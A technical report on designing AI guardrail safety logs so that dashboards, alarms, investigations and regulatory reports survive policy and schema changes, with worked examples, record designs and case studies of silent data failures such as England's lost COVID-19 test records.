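# Keeping AI safety logs consistent while guardrails and policies change

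## What safety telemetry records and who relies on it

Safety telemetry is the machine-readable records that a deployed AI system produces about its safety checks and what they did. Companies that offer AI products usually add guardrails, which are components outside the model that check inputs, outputs or actions against a policy. A guardrail may stop a request for bomb-making instructions, mask a card number in a reply, or hold an agent's payment until a person approves it. The system writes a record when a guardrail intervenes, and often when it lets something through.

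Engineers compute block rates from these records. Security teams attach alarms to them, investigators search them after something goes wrong, and companies use them to write the incident reports that some laws now require. These uses depend on an often unwritten agreement between the people who write the logging code and the people who use its output. If someone renames a field or splits a category, the software may keep running but produce an incorrect chart without an error message. Engineers call this a silent failure.

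### One request, from arrival to log entry

This report uses a fictional online shop's support assistant as its running example. The assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a day. Its first guardrail can log only two outcomes, "allow" and "block", and it blocks 12,000 requests a day, or 1.2%.

A customer asks a shop's assistant where order 58213 is, but the order belongs to someone else. The input check, a small classifier, first compares the question with the shop's policy and passes it because the assistant is meant to answer questions about orders. In the model call, the model looks up the order with a tool and drafts a reply that includes the other customer's name and home address. The output check finds personal data in the draft about someone other than the person asking. Its verdict, "block", is the decision. The intervention is the action the system takes in response. Here it discards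 the draft and sends a standard refusal, but another system might rewrite the reply, warn the user, route the request to another model, pause an agent or call a person. Finally, the logging code writes a record.

Uber runs much the same sequence in production. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that checks each user's request, and later the agent's final response, against a written list of what that agent is for. It outputs a single token, allow or block. The engineers want 90% of calls to finish within 100 milliseconds because the customer is waiting. The guardrail does not inspect the steps in between, so if the agent calls the wrong tool halfway through and the final response looks fine, the log will show two allow decisions.

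The decision and the intervention usually coincide, but logging them as one thing would hide the cases where they differ. In what Uber calls shadow mode, a new policy runs on a sample of live traffic without being enforced, so its decision may be "block" while the customer gets an ordinary answer. When the record is copied also matters, because Microsoft's telemetry library lets a developer open a guardrail record with the decision "allow" and change it once the evaluation has finished. Code that copies the record before then can copy the wrong decision.

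One request can also leave several records. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* for its NeMo Guardrails library describes a tree of records, with one for the request, one below it for each guardrail that ran, one below that for each action the guardrail took, and one for each model call. The support assistant's engineers chose a single record per request. If they had chosen one per check, nearly every request would leave two records, and the same 12,000 blocks would make up about 0.6% of records. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which one is shown could misjudge the block rate by a factor of two.

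### The record, field by field

This is what the assistant writes about order 58213:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "time": "2026-03-02T09:14:07Z",
  "request_id": "c41e-7730",
  "model": "shop-model-a",
  "guardrail": "support-filter",
  "policy_version": "12",
  "stage": "output",
  "category": "privacy",
  "decision": "block",
  "latency_ms": 83
}
```

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
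| `schema_version` | The edition of the record format |
| `time` | The moment of the decision, in universal time |
| `request_id` | An identifier that the other logs of this request carry too |
| `model` | The model that the assistant uses for the request |
| `guardrail` | The guardrail that ran |
| `policy_version` | An identifier for the exact rules and thresholds in force at that moment |
| `stage` | The check that settled the outcome, `input` or `output` |
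| `category` | The part of the policy at issue; empty for an allowed request |
| `decision` | `allow` or `block` |
| `latency_ms` | The time that the checks took, in milliseconds |

The shop deliberately leaves out the conversation text and keeps it in a separate store with tighter access, under the same `request_id`. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names for telemetry fields, makes message content opt-in in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and warns that this content probably contains personal data. By contrast, the example log in *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, includes the prompt.

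The schema is the agreed set of names, types, permitted values and meanings for these fields. Some teams write this agreement in a form that software can check, and call it a data contract. The producer is the software that writes the records, and a consumer is any dashboard, alert, report or person that reads them.

`stage` and `decision` are enumerations, fields with a defined list of values. An enumeration is closed if unknown values are rejected and open if they are accepted. Amazon's guardrail service has a closed one at the top of its response, where AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* permits only `NONE` and `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`. The kind of intervention appears further down, in the action listed for each filter. OpenTelemetry lets producers add custom values to many of its lists. Producers need that freedom because the eight predefined operations in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for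 GenAI agent and framework spans* include `chat` and `execute_tool` but none for applying a guardrail.

A field has a form and a meaning, which can change independently. The form is its name, type and permitted values, all of which a program can check. The meaning is the event that a value stands for. Vendors can use different values for roughly the same event. For example, a refused request is `BLOCK` in *SAFESHIELD*, `DENY` in Microsoft's library and `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` at AWS.

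The opposite case is harder to spot. NVIDIA's library has two engines, and both write a true-or-false field named `rail.stop`. In the default engine the field gives whether the guardrail stopped execution. In the newer engine it is `true` when the guardrail blocked the request and missing otherwise, so a query that counts passes by looking for `false` will find none. (The engines also differ in form: one writes `input` as the type of check and the other `Input`, which is enough to defeat a case-sensitive filter.)

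Even "block" needs a definition. Uber's system rejects prompts above a length limit before the classifier runs, and these make up 2.1% of its production traffic. At that rate, the support assistant would reject 21,000 requests a day for length alone, more than it blocks for safety. A type check can't settle whether `block` includes these rejections, because that depends on what the term means. "Allow" also needs a definition. AWS returns the number of characters the guardrail covered along with the total, because finding nothing is weaker evidence that the text is safe if the guardrail covered only half of it.

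### Four groups of consumers

**Operations dashboards** are for the people who keep the service running. These operators need counts of all requests, including allowed ones, to calculate rates. They also need latency figures and the ability to split every figure by model and policy version. They don't need message text, and Uber keeps raw text out of its routine metrics.

Latency can depend on whether a request is blocked or passes through the whole pipeline. *SAFESHIELD* includes one record of a blocked attack with a latency of 0 milliseconds and another of a harmless question that took 917 milliseconds to pass through the whole pipeline. If a dashboard averaged the two kinds together, a wave of attacks would make the system appear faster.

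A worse mistake is to treat the block rate as an error rate. Pal and colleagues stress that it is not one, because finding errors takes examples with known labels or a sample that people have judged independently. They put Uber's false-block rate, the share of legitimate interactions that the guardrail wrongly stops, below 1%. At a rate just under 1%, a million mostly legitimate requests would still produce close to 10,000 wrong blocks, which would be most of the assistant's 12,000. The dashboard therefore can't show whether those 12,000 blocks stopped mostly attacks or mostly legitimate requests.

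**Incident detection** uses the same fields but needs the records within minutes. The assistant averages 500 blocks an hour, and the shop has set an alarm to call an engineer at 1,000. The alarm counts only records that match the word `block` exactly. Amazon's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, uses guardrail data similarly. According to AWS's *BedrockGuardrailDetails*, a security finding can include the guardrail's action and up to ten content filters that matched.

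**Investigators** examine single cases after the fact, sometimes months later. They need `request_id` to connect the guardrail's verdict with the user, the model call and the tools involved. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* recommends that the caller generate one identifier and send it with both the prompt check and the response check. Matching records is harder without a shared identifier. Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* tells engineers to replace underscores with slashes and strip trailing equals signs so that tokens from two of the company's own logs match.

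Investigators also need to know which rules were in force at the time of an event. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that each redeployment be traceable to a documented reason, an evaluation record and an explicit approval. The `policy_version` field can identify the rules only if version 12 still refers to the same rules as it did in March. Uber ensures this by copying a policy's lists into a fixed snapshot at deployment, which later edits do not change. One check may also find several problems under different policies, so Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* allows a policy identifier and version on each finding. The support assistant's record has space for only one category and one version, which will be a problem when a check finds violations of more than one policy.

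A record of this kind is least useful for **regulatory reporting**. Regulators ask what happened in an incident and how serious it was, using categories that the law defines. In the case of order 58213, the guardrail worked and no address leaked, so there is probably nothing to report. If the output check had missed the address, there might well be an incident to report, but the record would read `allow`, with an empty category, among 988,000 others that day. The person filling in the report would need a link from that record to a complaint or a later review, and the first version of the log has no field for one.

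Companies are also sometimes unsure where to send a report. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) presents views gathered at three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025. One participant said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security vulnerability.

### Why these logs keep changing

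The meaning of a safety log entry can change over time because the entry records a judgment under a policy, and the policy, the judge and the thing judged all change. By contrast, a web server's status code 404 has meant "not found" since the 1990s. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to adapt to rapid vendor releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before switching them on.

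New models produce new quantities to record. OpenTelemetry changed its AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Release 1.41 added a field for counting reasoning tokens, the text that some models generate while working towards an answer. NVIDIA's newer engine fills in that field when the provider supplies the number, but its default engine never does.

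Agent tools add new kinds of events. Release 1.39 introduced fields for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. Google's guardrail service, Model Armor, logs prompts and responses for an ordinary model. For servers that use the protocol, it can log tool calls and tool responses, which a search written for prompts will not cover.

Retrained classifiers are harder to handle because every field in the log can stay the same. Uber mostly rewrites the classifier's list of permitted intents instead of retraining it, but the effect on a log is the same. In the test that Pal and colleagues published in October 2026, one round of rewording raised the share of off-topic messages that the guardrail blocked from 83.3% to 93.5% on the same set of messages. On live traffic, a dashboard would show more blocks, and the `decision` field would not show whether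 the guardrail had become stricter or users were behaving worse.

Revised usage policies have the same effect. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a usage policy, effective September 15, that narrowed its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content to cover only deceptive uses and voter targeting. A company that made the same change to its own guardrail would have logged fewer blocks for political content from that date, even though the category name stayed the same.

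New laws can require information that the original record lacks. A California law signed in September 2025 has, since January 1, 2026, required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The shop's record includes the time of the decision but not the time of discovery.

Adopting a shared vocabulary would spare a team some of these changes, but the vocabulary is not yet stable. OpenTelemetry has moved its AI conventions to a separate repository, according to its notice *Moved*. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, reports that as of August 21, 2026, the project had made no official release from that repository and still marked the conventions "Development".

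## How a changed log breaks dashboards and alerts without an error

The online shop replaces its first guardrail with one that can also rewrite a reply or send a conversation to a member of staff. A draft containing another customer's address, like the one about order 58213, may now go out with the address removed. Its record then contains `rewrite` instead of `block`. Traffic stays at 1,000,000 requests a day.

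| Records per day | Old guardrail | New guardrail | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `block` | 12,000 | 7,000 | −42% |
| `rewrite` | none | 4,000 | new |
| `human_review` | none | 1,500 | new |
| All interventions | 12,000 | 12,500 | +4% |
| `allow` | 988,000 | 987,500 | −0.05% |

The shop's main chart counts the records in which `decision` equals `block`. It shows a 42% fall on the day of the switch, although the assistant intervened slightly more often than before. A manager might conclude that attacks have fallen or that the new guardrail is too lenient, but the data support neither conclusion. Nothing raises an error, because `rewrite` is valid text, the database stores it, and the query correctly counts the records that match.

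Stricter validation would not fix the chart. If `decision` allows only a fixed set of values and the log collector discards records with any other value, 5,500 records a day disappear. The chart still shows 7,000, and an investigator who looks for a rewritten reply finds no record of it.

Adding a new value can also change what existing values mean when software stores an enumeration as numbers. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in HDFS, a system that spreads files across many machines. The software identified each type of storage by its position in a list. Developers added a new type in the middle, which moved every later type down one place, so the later numbers meant different things in the old and new versions. Suppose the shop had stored `allow` as 0 and `block` as 1, then put `rewrite` between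 them, making `rewrite` 1 and `block` 2. An old dashboard that still counted 1 as `block` would report the 4,000 daily rewrites as blocks and miss the 7,000 real blocks.

### The alarm that no longer fires

The shop's alarm uses the same count as the chart. Shortly before the switch, the shop had lowered the threshold from 1,000 blocks an hour to 750, which was 1.5 times the old guardrail's average of 500. The new guardrail averages 292 blocks an hour (7,000 a day). If an attack doubles the number of blocks, the count reaches 583 and the alarm doesn't go off. With the old guardrail, the same doubling would have brought the count to 1,000 and set off the alarm.

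Blocks now have to reach almost 2.6 times their average before the alarm fires. If rewrites and referrals to staff rise in the same proportion, the assistant will be intervening about 1,340 times an hour by then. Some attacks may never trigger the alarm, because if the guardrail responds mostly by rewriting replies, the number of blocks will hardly change.

This fault is harder to notice than the one in the chart. A sudden 42% fall gives someone a reason to investigate, but when an alarm fails to fire, it looks as if nothing is wrong.

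### Renamed fields and shifting meanings

If the developers had also renamed `decision` to `action`, a database with fixed columns would reject the old query, and the dashboard would display an error. But many log stores accept records with any fields and treat a missing field as empty, so in those stores the count of blocks would drop to zero.

Queries that exclude a value are less predictable. In standard SQL, a search for records where `decision` is not `allow` returns nothing once the field is gone, because a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false. Some log-search tools instead return every record that lacks `allow` in that field, so a chart that counts interventions this way would include every request. People usually notice when a busy chart drops to zero or jumps that sharply. A count that is often zero, such as payments blocked in a week, can be broken for months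 before anyone notices.

The same mistake can also cause an obvious failure. Zhang and colleagues describe an upgrade of Mesos, a program that manages clusters of computers, to a version that required an ID field the old version had never saved. The upgrade brought down every worker machine, which was far more disruptive than an empty chart but also hard to miss.

Labels inside a field can change too. In October 2020 the UK government's weekly contact tracing statistics began describing cases as managed or not managed by a local health protection team, instead of "complex" or "non-complex". Readers could learn of the change from a sentence in the report, but a script that added up the rows marked "complex" would have found none from that week on.

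A category may also keep its name while its contents change. If the shop's new policy extends `privacy` to customers' own addresses, a reply that repeats the customer's own delivery address becomes a privacy case. The chart for that category will rise, usually in a step on the date of the new policy, even if customers and the model behave as before. If real leaks happen to decrease at the same time, the two changes may cancel out and leave no visible step.

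Format checks on a record can't catch this. Zhang and colleagues found such a failure in Kafka, a system for passing streams of records between programs. A client on an old version sent a request with one field set to "default". The server, on a newer version, read the message correctly but interpreted "default" differently, and used an expiry time that did not exist. In another Kafka case, developers changed a data format without changing its version number. The shop would make the same mistake if it redefined `privacy` but kept writing `"schema_version": "1.0"`.

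### Units, denominators and rollouts

When a field's unit changes, the field still contains numbers of the right type. If a new guardrail logs latency in seconds instead of milliseconds, a check that took 83 milliseconds appears as 0.083. An alarm for checks slower than 500 milliseconds then won't go off even when customers wait ten seconds. A changed scale can also make a count too high. If a chart counts messages that a classifier scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a replacement classifier scores from 0 to 100, the chart will count almost every message.

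*Auto-Validate by-History* (2023), a paper on checking data pipelines that run on a schedule, gives a changed unit of measurement as an example of a silent failure. Machine-learning models that receive the data keep running, but their predictions are likely to be inaccurate.

Special values cause similar trouble. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) reports that HDFS gave compressed files a size of −1, while Spark, a data-processing program that read those files, required sizes of zero or more. Spark's jobs failed, which exposed the mismatch. But if a guardrail records a latency of −1 for a check it skipped, a dashboard that doesn't reject negative values will include the −1 in its average, and the service will look faster.

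A rate can change because its denominator changed. To save storage, the shop might log every intervention but only one in ten allowed requests. The day's log would then hold 98,750 allowed requests and 12,500 interventions, for a total of 111,250 records. A chart that divides blocks by records would show a block rate of 6.3%, up from 1.2% under the old guardrail. Attacks would appear to have increased fivefold, even though the number of blocks had fallen by 42%.

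Gradual rollouts make all of these symptoms harder to trace. Companies often install new software on a few servers at a time, so two versions write to the same log for days. If the shop moves a tenth of its traffic to the new guardrail each day, the count of blocks falls by 500 a day for ten days, from 12,000 to 7,000. This gradual decline looks more like a change in customers' behaviour than the effect of a release. The engineer who investigates it has no single date to start from, whereas a sudden drop on the release date would have pointed to the release.

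Old data can cause trouble after a rollout has finished. Zhang and colleagues describe an HDFS upgrade in which the new version loaded a file system snapshot saved before the upgrade. The old format lacked an index that the new version needed, and the new version did not build one. It later saved its own snapshot, also without the index. The upgrade appeared to work until the software failed to load that snapshot and all the files were lost.

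### Missing records that look like good news

If the shop's logging service crashes, the number of blocks in the log falls to zero. Zero is below 750, so the alarm stays off, as it would in a quiet hour. Any alarm that fires only above a threshold has this weakness unless someone has configured it to handle missing data.

Google had a similar outage, except that an automatic system acted on the false zero. According to Tang and colleagues, a monitor that engineers had taken out of service reported a usage of 0 for the system that handles user identities. A second system, which allocates computing capacity, treated the zero as the expected load and cut the identity system's allowance, causing a major outage that spread to YouTube and Gmail. Both systems worked as specified, but the allocation system interpreted the monitor's zero as "no load" when it meant "no measurement".

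A false report of success has the same effect as a false zero. Tang and colleagues also found that Spark reported success for jobs that had failed on YARN, the program running them. A dashboard built on those reports would have shown a healthy system while jobs were failing. The equivalent in a guardrail log would be a record reading `allow` for a request the classifier never examined because it timed out.

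Truncation drops only the data beyond some limit. If the shop exports its interventions with a tool that stops at 10,000 rows, the export will lose 2,500 of the day's 12,500, and the remaining rows will all be valid. With a single export, the truncation shows up as a count of exactly 10,000 day after day. The limit is much harder to notice if another program merges several exports into one total.

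### The lost COVID-19 records in England

The best-measured silent failure in a safety reporting pipeline comes from public health. In autumn 2020, laboratories in England sent positive COVID-19 test results to Public Health England, a government agency. The agency combined them and passed them to the public dashboard of case numbers and to NHS Test and Trace, which contacted infected people and asked whom they had met.

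According to *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020), one step of this process used XLS, an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. When the data outgrew the limit, the process failed to transfer the cases beyond it. The agency discovered the problem on the night of October 2 to 3. By then, 15,841 cases that should have appeared between September 25 and October 2 were missing from the official figures and had not reached the contact tracers. The patients had received their results as usual, so they had no reason to complain. An estimated 48,000 of their recent contacts had not heard from the tracers in time.

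A format limit caused this failure. The schema and the definition of a case had not changed, so a schema check on each surviving row would have passed. The figures looked plausible. In the seven days before the discovery, the dashboard reported an average of 4,853 new cases a day, with about 2,000 a day missing. After the backlog cleared, the average over the next seven days was 11,814. The UK government also had to revise its published contact-tracing statistics, so anyone who had saved the earlier edition had different numbers for the same weeks.

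Fetzer and Graeber used the accident to measure what contact tracing achieves. The limit had cut off cases regardless of where patients lived, so by chance some districts lost many more than others. They worked out each district's late cases from the gap between the date of a test and the date the case entered the published figures. They then used difference-in-differences, comparing how infections and deaths changed from before to after the loss in heavily and lightly affected districts. Their data covered 315 districts from July to the end of October.

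Fetzer and Graeber associated the failure with between 126,836 and 185,188 additional infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 additional deaths. The lower figure for infections is about eight for every late record. They advised against taking the sizes of these effects at face value, because infections spread across district borders and grow non-linearly. Their later journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), reports that properly traced cases led to 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks than the cases the system had initially missed.

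A later study, *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes...* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023), followed individual people instead of districts and found much less harm. It matched a list of 15,861 affected records, 20 more than the official count, to the contact-tracing database. It then compared the resulting 15,285 late cases with 43,742 cases from the same days that had gone through normally.

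Tracing of the late cases finished about six days after the test, compared with three for the others. Some additional spread followed. Of the people outside the household who had met an infected contact of a late case, 7.9% caught the virus, compared with 5.9% in the other group. Findlater and colleagues found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

Findlater and colleagues could follow only the contacts whom patients had named, and so few of them died that a small difference in deaths could have gone undetected. The district figures include everyone, but they may also include growth in infections unrelated to the lost records, because infections were already rising across the country, faster in some regions than in others. The individual records make the estimate of more than 1,500 deaths hard to accept as it stands, but they don't rule out harm among people whom no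 patient named. The size of the loss and its technical cause are not in dispute.

### How often such failures happen

Engineers have studied failures of this type most closely in open-source data systems. Zhang and colleagues examined 123 upgrade failures in eight of these systems, including Kafka and HDFS. In 77 of the failures (63%), two versions of the software were written with incompatible assumptions about the form of the same data (50 cases) or its meaning (27 cases). Of the 123 failures, Zhang and colleagues could date the discovery of 112, and testing before release had missed 70 of those.

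Tang and colleagues studied failures between separate systems, a situation more like that of a guardrail and a dashboard maintained by different teams. They collected 120 cases from seven open-source systems. Sixty-one arose when one system read or wrote another's data, and schema mismatches caused 32 of those. They also reviewed 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and attributed 11 to interactions between systems that each worked as specified.

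The share may be similar inside a large company. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which incompatible assumptions about data formats caused 21% of 112 severe incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

These numbers probably understate silent failures. About 70% of the upgrade failures had obvious symptoms such as a crash, and 89 of the 120 failures between systems also involved crashes. Only three of the failures in reading or writing data showed up as wrong results. The cases in both studies came from issue trackers, where a failure appears only after someone notices and reports it. Crashes are reported within hours, so they are more likely to be counted than wrong charts, which may never be reported.

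Automated testing can find faults without a user having to notice them. Han, P C and colleagues (2026) used it in *UpFuzz* to search for format incompatibilities during storage system upgrades. Six of the bugs they found crashed the whole cluster, and four lost or corrupted data.

Work on data pipelines, the chains of programs that feed dashboards and models, describes the silent cases better but seldom counts them. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists six recurring classes of failure but doesn't report how often each occurs. In one class, the owners of a column rename it, drop it or change its type, often without notice. Another includes changes in what a source system puts into a field. The symptom usually appears several steps away from the cause, according to the paper, so the team that sees the wrong number is often not the team that changed the log. Google considered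 the problem serious enough to build a system that checks several petabytes of machine-learning data a day. Google's paper *Data Validation for Machine Learning* names as one difficulty that such pipelines tend to "soldier on" when the data take an unexpected form.

There is little public evidence about AI safety logs themselves. The closest thing to a documented case is the `rail.stop` field, which NVIDIA's two guardrail engines fill in differently. NVIDIA's documentation shows that this difference could break a dashboard or alert without an error, but doesn't show that this has happened.

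*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurement, based on incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Of the alarms that monitors raised about generative AI services, 11.0% were false, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services. Chen and colleagues note that many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, and that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

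Content filter malfunctions made up 3.8% of the severe incidents that the study examined more closely. Some filters let harmful text through, and others blocked legitimate requests. Microsoft's policy kept the number of incidents out of the paper, so a reader can't tell how many cases the 3.8% represents. The study sorts root causes into infrastructure, configuration, code bugs, customer usage and operator error. A renamed log field that disabled an alarm could fall under configuration or code, and it would not be identifiable from the published percentages.

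## Designing a log record that outlasts the policy behind it

The shop's chart and alarm failed because the value `block` stood both for a policy violation and for the refusal that the customer received. A record survives the arrival of a new intervention better if it has separate fields for what a detector observed, which rule applied, what the guardrail decided and what the system then did. (A detector is a program that looks for one kind of content and usually gives it a score.)

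### Why a combined field fails

Suppose the shop had logged a true-or-false field named `blocked_for_violence`. Under policy version 12, the guardrail blocks any message that its violence detector scores at 0.80 or higher. This blocks customers' threats against delivery drivers, but also parents' questions about whether a violent video game is suitable for a ten-year-old. Version 13 allows the questions about games and passes the threats to a staff member.

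The field now has no correct value for a threat. `true` would record a block that never happened, and `false` would group the threat with questions about late parcels. The developers could add a second field, `escalated_for_threat`, but they would need another at the next policy change. With ten categories and six interventions, they could end up with 60 such fields. One field for the category and another for the intervention would need only 16 values in total.

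The old records are harder to repair. A `true` from March doesn't show whether the customer threatened a driver or asked about a game, so nobody can sort the March records under the new policy. A `false` could mean that the message was harmless, that it was violent but allowed, or that the detector never ran.

Separate fields help because their contents change for different reasons. A retrained detector changes the scores, a policy revision changes the rules, and a product release may add an intervention. With separate fields, when the shop introduced rewriting, a chart of violations would have risen from 12,000 to 12,500 a day, and a second chart would have shown rewrites replacing some blocks. Separate fields can't keep a category's meaning fixed. If a new policy widens `privacy`, the privacy count will still rise, but the policy version will change in the same records, so the analyst will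 know where to start investigating.

### An annotated record

In this record from the new guardrail, a customer asked about someone else's order. The assistant looked up the order and drafted a reply containing the other person's address, and the guardrail removed the address.

```json
{
  "event_id": "ev-7f3a91",
  "schema_version": "2.0",
  "time": "2026-06-15T10:22:31.418Z",
  "request_id": "d87b-1142",
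  "run_id": "run-20417",
  "parent_event_ids": ["ev-7f3a8e"],
  "model_version": "shop-model-b.3",
  "stage": "output",
  "observations": [
    {
      "detector": "personal-data",
      "detector_version": "7.2",
      "status": "scored",
      "score": 0.9134,
      "span": [41, 87]
    },
    {
      "detector": "threat",
      "detector_version": "3.0",
      "status": "timed_out"
    }
  ],
  "policy_version": "14",
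  "rules": [
    {
      "rule_id": "third-party-data",
      "detector": "personal-data",
      "threshold": 0.80
    }
  ],
  "categories": ["privacy"],
  "policy_result": "violation",
  "decided_by": { "type": "guardrail", "id": "support-filter-2" },
  "intervention": "rewrite",
  "latency_ms": 91,
  "content_ref": "txt-55c0e2",
  "extensions": {
    "shop.rewrite_template": "remove-address-v2"
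  }
}
```

Everything outside `extensions` is the stable core. The table leaves out the fields that work as they did in the first version.

| Field | Contents | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| `event_id` | An identifier for this record alone | A record that arrives twice counts twice |
| `run_id`, `parent_event_ids` | The agent's run, and the steps that led directly to this one | An investigator finds the leak but not the lookup behind it |
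| `model_version` | The exact model, not just its family | A model update looks like a change in customers |
| `observations` | Each detector's version, status, raw score and the characters it flagged | Nobody can recompute the decision |
| `policy_version`, `rules` | The policy in force, and the rules that matched | Nobody can explain the decision |
| `categories` | Every category that applied, as a list | A second violation in the same reply disappears |
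| `policy_result` | `violation`, `no_violation` or `not_evaluated` | Blocks have to stand in for violations |
| `decided_by` | The guardrail or person that made the decision | Automatic and human judgments get mixed up |
| `intervention` | What the system did, including `none` | A trial run looks like enforcement |
| `content_ref` | A pointer to the text, in a separate store | Investigators can't find the conversation |
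| `extensions` | Fields that only one team uses | Every experiment alters the core |

The decision field is now named `policy_result` because its meaning changed. If the shop had kept the name `decision`, old queries would have searched it for `block`, found only `violation`, and returned zero.

The guardrail writes `not_evaluated` when no rule matched but a required detector did not finish. In the example, the threat detector timed out, so its entry has a status but no score, because a score of 0 would have looked like a clean result.

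The threshold repeats what the policy version should already provide. It is still worth recording because it takes up only a few bytes, and a version number helps only as long as someone can find the old policy.

A step may depend on several earlier ones, so `parent_event_ids` is a list. Here it holds the identifier of the order lookup that returned the address. Tracing a step back this way requires intermediate steps to write records too, which they don't in Uber's guardrail because it checks only the request and the final response. Since one request can then produce several records, a dashboard that needs a rate per request has to count distinct `request_id` values instead of rows.

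The `decided_by` field matters most where people share the work with AI. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are insufficient for high-risk work done jointly by people and AI. It attributes many serious failures to breakdowns in delegation, oversight and repair rather than to a single bad output. This is a proposed reading of the law, and regulators may read it differently. The practical point still applies to the shop, because its guardrail sends 1,500 conversations a day to staff, and a log that stops at the referral can't show whether anyone looked at them.

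The reviewer's judgment should therefore get its own record, with the reviewer's role in `decided_by` and the guardrail's record as its parent. Editing the original would destroy the evidence of what the guardrail did. The same kind of link can connect a customer's complaint to an `allow` that turned out to be wrong, which the first version of the log couldn't do.

The extension area lets a team try out a field without requiring every consumer to adapt. Field names in it start with a prefix, such as `shop.`, so that two teams don't use the same name for different things. No shared chart or alarm should depend on an extension. Once a second team needs the field, it should move to the core, where changes go through the checks described in the next section. Someone also has to monitor what goes into the extension area, because developers can easily leave customers' messages in a free-form area.

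A record like this one takes up less than a kilobyte. A million records a day would take up less than 200 gigabytes over six months, even uncompressed, so saving storage is a weak reason to leave out scores and versions.

### Recomputing old decisions under a new threshold

A stored score lets an analyst work out what the guardrail would have decided under a different threshold. Suppose that the shop's 4,000 daily rewrites are exactly the drafts that the personal-data detector scores at 0.80 or higher. Policy version 15 lowers the threshold to 0.70. The scores from June 15, before the change, look like this:

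| Personal-data score | Requests on June 15 | At threshold 0.80 | At threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or higher | 2,600 | 2,600 violations | 2,600 violations |
| 0.80 to below 0.90 | 1,400 | 1,400 violations | 1,400 violations |
| 0.70 to below 0.80 | 2,100 | none | 2,100 violations |
| Below 0.70 | 988,900 | none | none |
| Never scored | 5,000 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,000 violations | 6,100 violations |

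On the first day of the new policy, the log contains 6,300 privacy violations, 2,300 (58%) more than the 4,000 originally counted for June 15. A manager wants to know whether customers' data are at greater risk. Recomputing the June 15 count with the new, lower threshold gives 6,100, so the threshold change accounts for 2,100 of the increase. The other 200 could come from the model, the customers or ordinary variation between days.

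The calculation requires scores for both allowed and blocked requests. If the shop had kept scores only for violations, it could have tested a higher cut-off of 0.90 but not the 0.70 it adopted, because the 2,100 extra cases had all been allowed. A random sample of allowed requests is enough to estimate totals. If the log keeps one in ten, it will hold about 210 of those cases, and the analyst can multiply by ten.

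The score also has to be precise enough. Rounding a score of 0.76 to 0.8 puts it on the wrong side of the old threshold. Some guardrails return only a level, such as low or high, so an analyst can recompute decisions only for thresholds that fall at the boundaries between levels.

Recomputation fails if the detector has changed. Version 8 of a detector may give a score of 0.74 to the same text that version 7 scored at 0.91, so comparing scores from both versions against one threshold is meaningless. The query has to select a single `detector_version`. To find out how version 8 would have judged the June traffic, the shop has to run it on the June texts, which is possible only if it still has them.

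When the detector is a language model, even a policy change can have this effect. The instructions for Uber's classifier include the list of permitted intents, so rewording the list changes the classifier's judgments, and there is no fixed score to compare with a new threshold. In such a system, the instructions need their own version number, and `detector_version` should change whenever they do.

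No one can recompute a score that never existed, either. The 5,000 requests that the table lists as never scored stopped at the input check, so the assistant never drafted a reply for the personal-data detector to examine. The same gap appears when a length limit rejects a message before the classifier runs, or when a detector processes only the first part of a long text.

Even a correct recomputation covers only the decision, not what would have followed. If the guardrail had stopped an agent at its second step, the third and fourth steps in the log would not have happened. A customer who received a refusal might have rephrased the question. The 6,100 is the number of June 15 drafts that would have broken the new rule, but the shop might have seen a different number of violations that day if the rule had been in force.

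### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has logging rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An assistant that answers questions about orders would not normally count as high-risk, but the rules would apply if the shop used it to screen job applicants.

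The main duties are in three articles, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their current wording.

**Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let companies using the system monitor its operation. A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A log without model, detector and policy versions would be poor evidence of when such a change took place.

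The article specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both articles cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, and both allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to set a different period.

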